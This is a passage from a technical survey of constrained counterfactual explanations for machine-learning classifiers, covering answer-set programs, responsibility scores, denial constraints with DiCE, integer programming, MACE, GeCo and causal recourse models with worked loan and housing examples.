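The step-by-step design can miss counterfactuals even without constraints. Bertossi and Reyes list ten, but not a sunny day with high temperature, high humidity and strong wind. Their classifier labels such a day "no", with products of about 0.041 for "no" and 0.004 for "yes". The day differs from the original in outlook, humidity and wind, but any two of these changes already produce a "no", so the program stops before it makes the third. This omission does little harm because the smaller sets of changes are better explanations.

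A more serious omission occurs when three yes/no features must all change. Working through the rules by hand shows that the program never makes the third change. After the second, the change rule requires the model to contain a record that differs from the current one in a single feature. The record from the previous step is already in the model and meets this requirement, so the solver adds no further record, because a stable model contains nothing unnecessary. If no smaller set of changes reverses the decision, the program has no stable models, which a user could easily mistake for proof that no counterfactual exists.

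A program can avoid these problems by choosing the final value of every feature at once. Newer versions of the language have choice rules that make this easy:

```
{ new(F, V) : value(F, V) } = 1 :- feature(F).
```

This line gives each feature *F* exactly one value *V* from its list, which may be the original value. Other constraints discard records with the old label and records that cannot exist. The credit-risk estimate becomes one feature with five values, and the program converts it into columns only when it calls the classifier. If age cannot fall, its list contains the present age and all higher ones, so applicants in the highest age group can keep their age and still change their income.

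### Responsibility scores with and without a constraint

A list of counterfactuals shows which changes would reverse a decision, but people may also want to know how much each feature value mattered. Bertossi uses a responsibility score, which he adapted from work on causation by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. To calculate it, one first finds the minimal sets of changes. A set is minimal if no smaller set of features within it could reverse the decision. The responsibility of a feature value *v* is then:

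responsibility(*v*) = 1 / (size of the smallest minimal set that changes *v*)

If *v* is in no minimal set of changes, its responsibility is 0. In the decision-tree example, normal humidity has a responsibility of 1, because changing it alone reverses the answer. Sunny outlook and weak wind each have a responsibility of 1/2, because they must change together. If rain and strong wind cannot occur together, both scores fall to 0.

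A constraint can also raise a score, as in the example of the classifier with three yes/no features, which gives (0, 1, 1) the unwanted label. Bertossi calculates the scores without a constraint. The last column of the table adds a new calculation, which assumes that (0, 0, 1) cannot exist.

| Features changed | Resulting record | Minimal without a constraint? | Minimal if (0, 0, 1) cannot exist? |
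|---|---|---|---|
| Second | (0, 0, 1) | Yes | Excluded |
| First and second | (1, 0, 1) | No | Yes |
| Second and third | (0, 0, 0) | No | Yes |

Without the constraint, changing the second feature alone can reverse the decision, so its value has a responsibility of 1 and the values of the other two features have 0. With the constraint, the two larger sets become minimal, and all three values have a responsibility of 1/2.

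All three values now have the same score, even though the second feature changes in both remaining counterfactuals, while the first and third are alternatives to each other. The score cannot show this difference because it depends only on the size of the smallest set. A cautious query would show it, because only the change to the second feature appears in every model.

The result also depends on the exact definition of responsibility. When other features change along with the one being scored, Bertossi and Reyes require that those other changes alone leave the label the same, so that the scored feature makes the difference. The first feature can reverse the decision only if the second changes too. But changing the second alone gives (0, 0, 1), which the classifier already labels differently, even though the record cannot exist. If that label still counts, the first and third features keep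 a score of 0 under this definition, while the second still falls to 1/2.

### Building the constraint into a probability distribution

The responsibility score does not depend on how many alternative values would reverse a decision. If only one of a feature's 100 possible values would reverse it, the feature's present value still has a responsibility of 1, because a single change is enough. Bertossi therefore describes a second score that averages over the possible values.

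To calculate it, one gives the unwanted label the number 1 and the other label 0. One may first change some other features, as long as the label stays at 1. Then one lets the feature in question vary and calculates the average label:

score = (1 − average label) / (1 + number of other features changed)

Bertossi uses the smallest number of other changes that gives a score above zero. If there are several ways to make that many changes, Bertossi takes the highest score. In the example with 100 equally likely values, the average label is 0.99 and the score is 0.01.

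The average depends on how likely each record is, so a constraint can enter through the probabilities. If *P* is the original distribution and χ is the constraint, the new probability of any group of records *A* is:

*P*(*A* given χ) = *P*(*A* and χ) / *P*(χ)

Mathematicians call this conditioning. It gives every forbidden record a probability of zero and scales up the other probabilities in proportion so that they add up to 1. If eight records are equally likely and a constraint forbids one of them, each of the remaining seven has a probability of 1/7. Bertossi gives the example of a constraint that nobody under 20 has an overdraft above $50,000. Conditioning works with any set of constraints on single records, provided that at least one record with a positive probability satisfies them all.

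This method gives different scores for the classifier with three features. Assume again that all eight records are equally likely. Without a constraint, the second feature can be 0 or 1 while the others keep their original values. The labels are 0 and 1, so the average and the score are both 1/2. If (0, 0, 1) cannot exist, the second feature can only keep its original value, and its score without any other change is zero. After a change to the first or third feature, the average over the second is again 1/2, but the formula now divides by 2, which gives a score of 1/4.

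| Feature value | Responsibility: no constraint | Responsibility: (0, 0, 1) excluded | Average-based score: no constraint | Average-based score: (0, 0, 1) excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First = 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Third = 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column come from the score's definition, not from the probabilities. Like the definition that Bertossi and Reyes use, it requires the accompanying changes to leave the label at 1. The first and third features can help reverse the decision only if the second changes too, but changing the second alone already reverses it.

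Restricting the changes produces counterfactuals that an applicant can read and a bank can check. Conditioning produces only scores, but it can use what is known about how common different records are. It also works with other scores that rely on probabilities, such as Shap, a widely used score based on game theory. However, conditioning depends on the accuracy of the original distribution. If that distribution treats income and education as independent, conditioning on a rule about age and overdrafts won't correct the error.

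Bertossi recommended comparing the two approaches in experiments. Standard answer-set solvers offer little support for probabilities, so Bertossi and Reyes had to store them as whole-number percentages. In his 2021 overview, Bertossi suggested further work on probabilistic versions of answer-set programming.

### Database repair and the cost of computation

Bertossi's programs grew out of earlier ones for repairing databases. A database needs repair if it breaks one of its constraints. In one of Bertossi's examples, a database has four entries, and one of them conflicts with two others. The two minimal repairs are to delete that entry or to delete the two it conflicts with. A repair program has a rule with "or" that deletes one of the entries in each conflict, and each stable model describes one repair. Weak constraints then select the repair with the fewest deletions.

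The tennis example has the same structure, since the program can change humidity alone or change both outlook and wind. Bertossi makes the connection exact by treating the unwanted label as a constraint violation, so that a counterfactual is a repaired version of the original record. In a database, replacing a value with a blank is often enough to remove a conflict in one step, because a blank cannot match anything. A classifier, however, needs a new value, and the label depends on which value the program chooses.

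Database entries can also have responsibility scores, which measure how much each entry contributes to a query's answer. Bertossi describes a university database in which John teaches two courses. Removing John from the list of teachers requires deleting both course entries, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If everyone in the table of departments must teach a course in their department, deleting both course entries requires deleting John's department entry too, and the responsibility of each course entry falls to 1/3.

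The link with databases also shows how hard responsibility scores can be to compute. Bertossi turns each database entry into a yes/no feature, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "delete". The classifier gives the label 1 if a fixed query is still true of the remaining entries. Each feature value then has the same responsibility as the corresponding entry. For some queries, deciding whether an entry's responsibility exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete. The same is therefore true for some classifiers, even ones that label any single record quickly.

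A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. The difficulty here comes from the number of features. With three yes/no features, a program can check all eight possible records, but with 50 there are more than a quadrillion.

Answer-set programs that use "or" can express problems that researchers believe are even harder. Bertossi argues that his programs avoid this difficulty because they are head-cycle-free. To test for this property, one draws an arrow from each of a rule's conditions, except those with "not", to each statement in its conclusion. The program is head-cycle-free if no loop of arrows passes through two alternatives of the same "or" rule. A programmer can then replace each "or" rule with several rules that use "not", just as the two rules about Ann replace a single "or" rule.

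Bertossi's argument covers only the arrows from one record to the next, but longer chains can form loops. In the example with three features, single changes lead from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and back to (1, 1, 1). All four records have the unwanted label, so the change rule applies to each. The loop contains both (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which are alternatives in the rule that changes (0, 1, 1), so by the definition above the program is not head-cycle-free. A program that chooses all the final values at once is head-cycle-free, because none of its records leads to another.

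## Denial constraints and solver-based search

Bertossi's programs change a record and enforce the constraints in a single search, while Asael and colleagues use two steps. An existing program first proposes counterfactuals without regard to the constraints, and a solver then moves each one to the nearest record that satisfies them. Asael and colleagues use denial constraints, a kind of rule from database management that keeps contradictory entries out of a table.

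### One-record and two-record constraints

A denial constraint lists conditions that may not all hold at once. In a one-record constraint, each condition compares a feature with a fixed value, using =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥. The rule about doctorates has two such conditions:

for every record *t*: not (*t*.age < 17 and *t*.education = Doctorate)

A two-record constraint may also compare a feature in one record with the same feature in another. The housing rule about floor space has this form:

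for all records *t*₁ and *t*₂: not (*t*₁.type = *t*₂.type and *t*₁.bedrooms > *t*₂.bedrooms and *t*₁.bathrooms > *t*₂.bathrooms and *t*₁.sqft < *t*₂.sqft)

If *D* is the database and Σ is the set of denial constraints, an altered record *x′* must meet this condition:

*D* ∪ {*x′*} satisfies Σ, and *x′*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ for every immutable feature *j*

The database already satisfies Σ, so the program only has to check *x′* by itself and in pairs with existing records. Each existing record turns a two-record constraint into a limit on *x′*. Suppose the database contains a condo with two bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,400 square feet. Substituting it for *t*₁ rules out any condo with fewer bedrooms, fewer bathrooms and more than 1,400 square feet. Substituting it for *t*₂ rules out any condo with more bedrooms, more bathrooms and less than 1,400 square feet.

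Several denial constraints together can express any logical combination of conditions on a single record. But no condition may compare two features of the same record, so a rule that nobody has worked for more years than they have lived would need a separate constraint for each age. Denial constraints also apply to everyone in the database, so they can't express a rule about one person's change, such as a ban on getting younger. Asael and colleagues restrict changes mainly by holding chosen features fixed. In one test, they also ruled out a change from "widowed" to "never married" by making its distance infinite.

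### Propose, project and check the label

To find *k* counterfactuals, the method works as follows:

1. Put the original record in a queue.
2. Take the first record from the queue and use DiCE to propose *k* counterfactuals for it. DiCE is a program by Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan that looks for counterfactuals close to a record but different from one another. It keeps the immutable features fixed and ignores the denial constraints.
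3. Move each proposal to the nearest record that satisfies the constraints. This step is the projection.
4. Run the classifier on the result. If the result has the desired label, keep it. If not, add it to the end of the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are at least *k* results, then choose *k* of them.

The fourth step is necessary because the projection takes no account of the classifier and may undo the change that reversed the decision.

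The program builds the final set one counterfactual at a time, each time adding the one that gives the set the highest score. The score is two-thirds of the set's diversity minus one-third of its average distance from the original record. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + *d*) for each pair of counterfactuals at distance *d* from each other. For two counterfactuals, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. Diversity never exceeds 1, so even the largest possible gain in diversity offsets an increase of only 2 in the average distance, which has no upper limit.

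Every record the method returns has the desired label and satisfies the constraints. It may not be the nearest such record to the original, because the solver minimises the distance from DiCE's proposal instead. The method also can't prove that no consistent counterfactual exists. If none exists, the basic loop can run forever, because each record that fails the check goes back into the queue.

### Why projection is hard and how to speed it up

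Asael and colleagues prove that projection is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even if each constraint concerns only a single record. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes/no values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three alternatives, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". This clause fails only if *a* and *b* are "no" and *c* is "yes", and a denial constraint can forbid exactly that combination. With one such constraint per clause, a record that satisfies all the constraints is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so a fast way to decide whether such a record exists would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

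This proof works only if the database is empty. In the method, the database contains the original record and satisfies the constraints, so at least one consistent record is always known. Finding the nearest consistent record is still hard. Suppose all features are yes/no and each constraint forbids two of them from both being "no". A record with "yes" everywhere is consistent. But to project a record with "no" everywhere, the solver must find the smallest set of features to change to "yes" that includes at least one from each pair. This is the vertex cover problem, which is also NP-hard.

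Asael and colleagues compute the projection with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Such a solver takes a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Some solvers, including this one, can also minimise a quantity such as distance. The program gives the solver one variable per feature and one forbidden combination for each pairing of a constraint with a database record. For one census dataset, there are more than seven million of these combinations.

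Caching and filtering both reduce the work without changing which records are consistent. The forbidden combinations depend on the database and the constraints but not on the proposal, so with caching the program can build them once and reuse them for every projection. Filtering leaves out database records that could never conflict with the proposal. For example, if the property type is immutable, a condo will never break the floor-space rule against a house, so the solver can ignore all the houses. Caching made the search up to 63 times faster and suits a company that has to explain many decisions. Filtering needs less preparation and suits cases with only a few decisions to explain.

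A third addition requires each new projection to differ from all earlier ones by more than one median absolute deviation (MAD) in at least a set number of features. This prevents the search from repeating similar projections, but it can exclude the nearest consistent record.

### The Manhattan condo

For the one-bedroom, one-bathroom Manhattan condo of 679 square feet, Asael and colleagues held the property type and neighbourhood fixed and asked for three counterfactuals. The first round went as follows:

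| DiCE's proposal: bedrooms, bathrooms, square feet | After projection | Over $1 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1,750 | 1, 1, 704 | No |
| 4, 1, 2,365 | Unchanged | Yes |
| 6, 3, 4,103 | 4, 2, 3,075 | Yes |

The first proposal breaks the floor-space rule. The nearest consistent record has 704 square feet, but adding 25 square feet doesn't change the label. The program therefore queued this smaller condo and gave it to DiCE in the second round. After projection, two of the three new proposals had the desired label. One has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet, and the other has four bedrooms, one bathroom and 2,393 square feet. From the four successful records, the program chose the one with three bathrooms and the two from the first round.

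### A limit set by one listing

The paper prints three condos from the dataset: the one in Manhattan with 1,400 square feet, one in Brooklyn with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 704 square feet, and one in Staten Island with two bedrooms, four bathrooms and 1,568 square feet. Applying the floor-space rule by hand to these three gives the following limits for a one-bedroom condo:

| Bathrooms | Condos with more bedrooms and more bathrooms | Largest floor space allowed |
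|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manhattan, Brooklyn, Staten Island | 704 |
| 2 | Staten Island | 1,568 |
| 3 | Staten Island | 1,568 |
| 4 | None | No limit |

The Brooklyn listing that sets the 704-square-foot limit is very small for three bedrooms and two bathrooms, so it may be unusual or contain a mistake. Either way, it caps the size of every one-bedroom, one-bathroom condo in the city. If the rule compared only properties in the same neighbourhood, the limit in Manhattan would be 1,400 square feet. That would still exclude the first proposal, although a one-bedroom loft of 1,750 square feet is possible.

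The rule is also easy to avoid by adding bathrooms. One more bathroom more than doubles the permitted floor space, and a condo with one bedroom and four bathrooms could be any size. Another of the paper's rules limits Manhattan homes to four bathrooms, but no rule relates the number of bathrooms to the number of bedrooms. A constraint against one-bedroom condos with three or more bathrooms would exclude the odd result and would be consistent with all the printed listings.

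As Asael and colleagues argue, overly specific rules only narrow the choice and never let in an invalid record, but they can exclude a reasonable counterfactual and leave a stranger one as the best available. With the paper's MADs, the distance from the original is 1.76 for the enlarged condo and 2 + 889/608.5, or about 3.46, for the one with three bathrooms. A rule that excludes the enlarged condo therefore leaves the owner with a counterfactual that is almost twice as far away and harder to believe. The paper reports that none of its counterfactuals violate a constraint, which means that they agree with a particular dataset and a particular list of rules. Whether they are realistic depends on the quality of both.

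### Three other ways to state constraints

Other researchers have given solvers different kinds of rules. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* uses integer programming. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) presents MACE, a system that turns the whole search into logical formulas. *GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) introduces a rule language called PLAF and searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidates and keeps the best.

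| Method | Rules it can express | What it needs from the classifier | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial constraints with DiCE | Forbidden combinations in one record or across two; fixed features | Labels, plus the effect of small input changes on its score, which DiCE uses | Results satisfy the rules |
| Integer programming | Limits on each feature's change; linear conditions that link changes | A linear formula with known weights | The cheapest listed action, or proof that there is none |
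| MACE | Logical combinations of linear conditions on the original and altered records | A complete description that software can translate into a formula | A result within a chosen tolerance of the nearest |
| GeCo | If–then rules on the original and altered records; combinations found in a database | Only its output | Results satisfy the rules |

### Integer programming

In an integer program, some variables must be whole numbers and all the conditions are linear. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* lists the possible changes to each feature in advance. For change *k* to feature *j*, the variable *v*ⱼₖ is 1 if the solver selects the change and 0 if it does not. If *a*ⱼₖ is the size of the change and *w*ⱼ is the feature's weight in the classifier, the problem is:

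minimise Σ costⱼₖ × *v*ⱼₖ subject to Σ *w*ⱼ × *a*ⱼₖ × *v*ⱼₖ ≥ the points the applicant lacks, with at most one change per feature

Suppose an applicant is 3 points short of approval. Closing one credit card adds 1 point at a cost of 1, closing two adds 2 points at a cost of 3, and opening a savings account adds 2 points at a cost of 2. The lowest-cost solution is to close one card and open the account, which costs 3 in total. If another rule allows only one of the two features to change, the applicant can gain at most 2 points, and the solver proves that no permitted action leads to approval. In the paper's experiments, the solver took less than 0.1 seconds to find the best action or prove that none existed.

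The program calculates every cost beforehand, so costs can follow any pattern. For instance, closing the second card can have a higher cost than closing the first. However, a coarse list may miss a lower-cost change between two listed values. The paper shows how to choose a list fine enough to avoid this and also describes a version without a list, which allows only linear costs.

Kothari and colleagues use integer programming to list every record a person can reach, which they need to prove that a prediction is fixed. Their solver finds the smallest permitted action, adds a condition that excludes it, and repeats until no actions remain. They use the classifier only after the list is complete, so it can be of any kind, not just linear. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) applies the same technique to changes in one feature at a time, along with any changes to other features that the rules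 require. The technique becomes impractical when a person can reach too many records to list.

Integer programs can also describe more complicated classifiers directly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys such programs for neural networks, nearest-neighbour classifiers and tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. For tree ensembles, it describes OCEAN, a program by Axel Parmentier and Vidal whose variables track the altered record's path through every tree.

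### MACE: the classifier as a formula

MACE starts by translating the classifier into a logical formula. Consider a decision tree that approves anyone with an income of at least £45,000 and, below that, anyone with savings of at least £20,000. Its formula has one line for each path through the tree:

(income ≥ 45,000 and label = approve)
or (income < 45,000 and savings ≥ 20,000 and label = approve)
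or (income < 45,000 and savings < 20,000 and label = refuse)

To explain a refusal, MACE adds the conditions that the label is "approve", that the altered record satisfies the constraints, and that its distance from the original is at most δ. An SMT solver then searches for a record that meets all these conditions.

The solver only determines whether such a record exists, so MACE finds the nearest one by repeatedly halving the range of possible distances, which it scales from 0 to 1. It first checks for a record within a distance of δ = 0.5. If the solver finds one, MACE checks 0.25 next, and if the solver proves that there is none, MACE checks 0.75. After ten calls, the remaining range is narrower than 0.001, and the solver has proved that no permitted counterfactual is closer than the lower end of that range.

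If the constraints exclude every counterfactual, all of these calls fail. The published procedure tests only values of δ below 1, so it doesn't quite prove that none exists. One more call without the distance condition would complete the proof.

The constraint formula can include rules such as "if education rises, age must rise", but Karimi and colleagues used only simple rules in their experiments. These rules kept values within the ranges found in the data, ensured that encoded categories were valid, and held some features fixed or let them move in only one direction. They left correlations between features to future work.

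They describe MACE as "model-agnostic" because it can handle many types of classifier, but it needs the details of each one. A bank could use it on its own software, while an outside researcher who can only submit applications and see the decisions could not. Complicated classifiers also produce formulas that are hard to solve. With no constraints beyond valid values and a tolerance of 0.00001, the average times on the Adult census data were:

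| Classifier | Average time per counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a linear classifier | 7 seconds |
| Decision tree | 20 seconds |
| Random forest, a tree ensemble | 85 seconds |
| Neural network with two layers of ten units | 44,470 seconds, or about 12 hours |

These times are for the distance that sums the scaled changes. Each unit in the network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. This adds an "or" to the formula, so the number of possible cases can double with every unit.

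### GeCo and its rule language

PLAF rules can refer to the original record, written `x`, and the altered one, written `x_cf`. One of the paper's examples is:

```
GROUP education, income
PLAF x_cf.gender = x.gender
PLAF x_cf.age >= x.age
PLAF IF x_cf.education > x.education
     THEN x_cf.age > x.age + 4
```

The first line limits education and income to pairs of values that occur together in the database. It can also prevent errors in encoded categories, since the columns for a person's marital status never contain two 1s in real data. The second and third lines are transition constraints. The last rule links two changes and includes arithmetic, which denial constraints do not allow.

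PLAF cannot generally express rules that compare the altered record with other records, such as the floor-space rule. `GROUP` does use the database, but more strictly. If an analyst grouped bedrooms, bathrooms and floor space, GeCo would accept only combinations that exactly match a listing. With the printed listings, it would reject both the condo with 1,750 square feet and the one with three bathrooms. It would also reject one with two bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,401 square feet, although a real listing differs by only one square foot.

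GeCo enforces the rules while it builds each candidate. For an applicant who is 22 and has education level 3, the last rule requires an age above 26 for any education level above 3. If the search raises education to level 4 but leaves the age at 22, GeCo repairs the candidate by choosing an age above 26 from the database.

Repairs could repeat endlessly if a change in education required a change in age, which required another change in education. PLAF therefore forbids such loops between rules, so GeCo can apply repairs in a fixed order. An analyst can write a rule that only rejects a combination of values by giving it an impossible conclusion, such as 1 = 2. GeCo can't repair candidates that break such a rule, so it discards them.

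GeCo begins its search with candidates that change one feature or group of features. It ranks the counterfactuals by distance and places them ahead of candidates that still have the old label. It keeps the best 100 candidates, changes them further and combines some of them. By default, it stops when the best five are all counterfactuals and another round produces nothing better.

GeCo's search needs only the classifier's output, but it may miss the nearest counterfactual. Schleich and Zhang tested it on artificial classifiers for which they knew the nearest counterfactual. GeCo always found a counterfactual at or near the minimum distance, even when 12 features had to change. Drawing five times as many values brought the results closer to the minimum but took about twice as long.

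Schleich and Zhang also compared GeCo with MACE on decision trees. GeCo was about 20 times faster on average and took less than 0.3 seconds per explanation. On a set of credit records, GeCo changed 1.27 features on average and MACE changed 3.39. GeCo's counterfactuals were also closer on average, even though only MACE guarantees a result near the minimum.

MACE's tolerance probably explains this. The solver may return any record within the distance limit, including one with small, unnecessary changes. In one example, GeCo raised a person's capital gains to $4,787, while MACE raised them to $4,826 and also added a capital loss of $20. The comparison used a tolerance of 0.001, which can correspond to a large amount of money when a feature has a wide range. In Karimi and colleagues' own tests with decision trees on the credit data, MACE's counterfactuals were 66% closer than the nearest suitable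 record in the dataset at this tolerance, and 96% closer at a tolerance of 0.00001.

### Newer solvers for tree ensembles

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the SMT solver with constraint programming. Each variable has a list of possible values, and the solver removes those that cannot be part of a solution. The paper's program, CPCF, uses the fact that a decision tree compares each number with a few thresholds. If the trees in an ensemble split income only at £30,000 and £45,000, all incomes between them lead to the same output. The solver therefore has to consider only three ranges of income and can still find the exact minimum.

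CPCF can hold features fixed, restrict the direction in which they change and limit their values. It can also require counterfactuals to be plausible according to an isolation forest, a set of trees that detects unusual records by how few splits separate them from the rest. On the Adult data, this requirement raised CPCF's median time from 4.6 to 10.9 seconds. OCEAN supports the same requirement, and its time rose from 10.3 to 27 seconds.

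The researchers compared CPCF with OCEAN, MACE and a method based on maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), in which a solver must satisfy some logical conditions and minimizes the total penalty for breaking the others. MaxSAT did best on forests in which each tree casts one vote, while CPCF did best when trees contribute numerical scores. MACE was the fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons, but some of these used boosted trees, which it doesn't support.

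A faster method gives applicants essentially the same explanation sooner, since all four methods solve the same problem exactly or to within a small tolerance. Changing the rules, however, can change the explanation. Iakovets and colleagues tested this by giving several search methods the same feasible set as their program, PACE. Even random search matched PACE on how often it reversed the decision and how few features it changed. They used only one dataset, and random search would do worse if few of the permitted records had the desired label.

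## Causal constraints: when changing one feature changes others

The rule "more education implies greater age" prevents a search from giving a 30-year-old a master's degree while leaving their age at 30. It doesn't specify how old the person would be instead. Nor does it specify which feature changes in response to the other, since it is logically equivalent to "if age does not rise, education does not rise". When GeCo repairs a candidate that breaks such a rule, it picks any permitted age from the database. The repaired record satisfies the rule, but it doesn't predict what would happen to this person.

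A causal model predicts how changing one feature changes others. For example, it can predict that a pay rise will increase an applicant's savings by a certain amount, while a gift to the savings account will leave the salary unchanged. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, argue that the feasibility of a counterfactual depends on causal knowledge, which statistical constraints alone cannot replace. For example, master's degrees may be common in the data among people of the applicant's present age, but the applicant cannot earn one without getting older.

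### Structural causal models

Researchers usually express causal knowledge as a structural causal model, a framework associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has one equation for each feature:

*X*ᵢ := *f*ᵢ(causes of *X*ᵢ, *U*ᵢ)

The symbol := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side. The background term *U*ᵢ stands for everything else that affects the feature for a particular person, such as an inheritance or a habit of thrift. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect produces the causal graph. The graph usually has no loops, so a program can calculate the features one after another, starting with those that have no causes in the model.

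An action replaces a feature's equation with a fixed value, which Pearl writes as do(*X*ᵢ := *a*). The feature then no longer depends on its usual causes, but other features still depend on it.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use three steps from Pearl's work to calculate what an action would do for one person:

1. Infer the background terms from the person's present record.
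2. Apply the action by replacing the equations of the features that the person changes.
3. Recompute the other features, keeping the background terms the same.

The first step makes the result specific to the person, because two people with the same salary may have different background terms for savings. If each background term is simply added to its equation, the steps reduce to one formula for every feature that the action doesn't set directly:

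*x′*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ(new values of its causes) − *f*ᵢ(old values of its causes)

### The salary and savings example

Karimi and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a lender that approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, which gives a total of $200,000. In this example, savings follow the equation:

savings := 0.3 × salary + *U*

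The equation predicts savings of $22,500 for this salary, so the applicant's background term is $2,500. If the applicant's salary rises to $85,000, savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 to the total, 1 directly and 1.5 through savings.

A search that treats the features as independent finds that either salary must reach $100,000 or savings must reach $30,000. The paper compares the options by dividing each change by the feature's range in the data. It reports that, on this scale, the direct increase in savings is about twice as large as the pay rise to $85,000. The table uses invented ranges of $200,000 for salary and $50,000 for savings, which reproduce this ratio.

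| Change | Final salary | Final savings | Distance between records | Cost of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise savings directly | $75,000 | $30,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Raise salary and let savings respond | $85,000 | $28,000 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Raise salary and hold savings fixed | $100,000 | $25,000 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The nearest record is the one with higher savings, but the smaller pay rise requires the least direct change by the applicant. The two differ because distance counts every change in the record, including those the applicant doesn't make directly. An applicant who followed the advice to earn $100,000 would need a pay rise two and a half times as large as necessary and would reach a total of $262,500.

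The extra savings may not be free, because the applicant has to put aside $3,000 that they could have spent. The money will also take time to build up, and the equation leaves out this delay, so the applicant may not qualify on the day the pay rise begins.

Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. In another of the paper's examples, a farming team wants a higher yield from its rice paddy, and the counterfactual is a site at a higher altitude. If temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres, the colder conditions there may cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features that differ in a counterfactual produces the exact counterfactual record only if those features do not affect others.

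They also tried their method on German credit data, using equations fitted by linear regression. For a 32-year-old man whom the classifier considered a risk, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Under the causal search's recommendation, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the predicted repayment period from 24 months to 22. This took 42% less effort. Among 50 people, actions based on the nearest counterfactual took more effort on average than those from the causal search, by 39% with a logistic regression classifier and 65% with a decision tree.

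The causal search was certain to do at least as well as the nearest counterfactual on the measure it minimizes, because it can choose any permitted action, including those the nearest counterfactual suggests. The percentages measure how much the fitted equations mattered, and they hold only if those equations are right.

### Choosing the right kind of action

Replacing an equation with a fixed value isn't always realistic. Suppose the applicant receives a pay rise of $4,000 and a gift of $3,000. If the model fixes savings at $28,000, the total is $219,000 and the lender refuses. But the applicant will presumably keep saving part of their salary, so savings rise by another $1,200 to $29,200 and the total reaches $225,000.

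Karimi and colleagues call the second kind of action additive, because it adds to the effect of the usual causes instead of replacing it. In their example, a doctor adds insulin to a patient's blood without switching off the body's own regulation. The model contains no information about which kind applies, so the analyst has to decide before the search begins.

A causal model also distinguishes features that can change from features that a person can change directly. A credit score, for example, can change, but nobody can change it directly. A search that treats features as independent has to either freeze the score or let the applicant set it at will. A causal search can forbid direct changes to the score but still update it when the applicant pays off a debt.

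In the loan example, if savings must stay the same, salary must too, since any pay rise would affect savings. Karimi and colleagues therefore forbid changes to everything that causes a feature when the feature itself must not change.

### Building causes into a penalty

Mahajan and colleagues add causal knowledge to the distance measure, so that it can work with many existing search methods. Features without known causes keep the usual distance from their original values. For a feature *v* with known causes, the search instead penalises this distance:

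distance between *x′*ᵥ and *f*ᵥ(new values of its causes)

In the loan example, the target for savings is 0.3 times the new salary, which is the average savings of people who earn that much. The target omits the applicant's background term of $2,500. If the penalty were strong enough to hold savings at the target, the applicant would need a salary of $90,000 instead of $85,000. Karimi and colleagues make the general point that the method has no explicit step for inferring what is particular to the individual.

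They also object that the penalty discourages people from acting on any feature that has causes. A gift that raises savings to $30,000 moves them further from the predicted $22,500, so the search counts it as a violation. The search therefore tends to favour changes in features without causes, which often include age, gender and birthplace. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends cutting the link between the changed feature and its causes, while keeping the links between all other features and their causes.

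Exact equations are often unavailable, so Mahajan and colleagues also offer simpler penalties. For a feature that may only rise, the penalty is the size of any drop. If one feature tends to increase another, they fit a straight line to the data and require a positive slope. Their example treats education as a cause of age. Studying doesn't make people older, since both increase because time passes, but the assumption is a workable shortcut when time is not among the features.

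One method trains an autoencoder to generate counterfactuals, penalizing records that are far from the original or have the wrong label. The trained autoencoder can then quickly generate counterfactuals for applicants who were not in the training data, without a new search for each one.

People can also teach this generator rules that are hard to write down, by labelling its suggestions as feasible or infeasible. Further training then makes its output more like the feasible suggestions and less like the others. This could capture personal limits, such as family ties that keep someone in a city. However, an "infeasible" label doesn't identify which change was the problem, so the generator may need many labels to learn a rule that an expert could state in one line.

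*FCx* combines expert rules with causal discovery, the inference of a causal graph from data. Before training its generator, it runs the PC algorithm, a standard discovery method. The algorithm connects features, then removes connections between those that are statistically independent once other features are taken into account. It then adds directions to the remaining connections where the tests allow.

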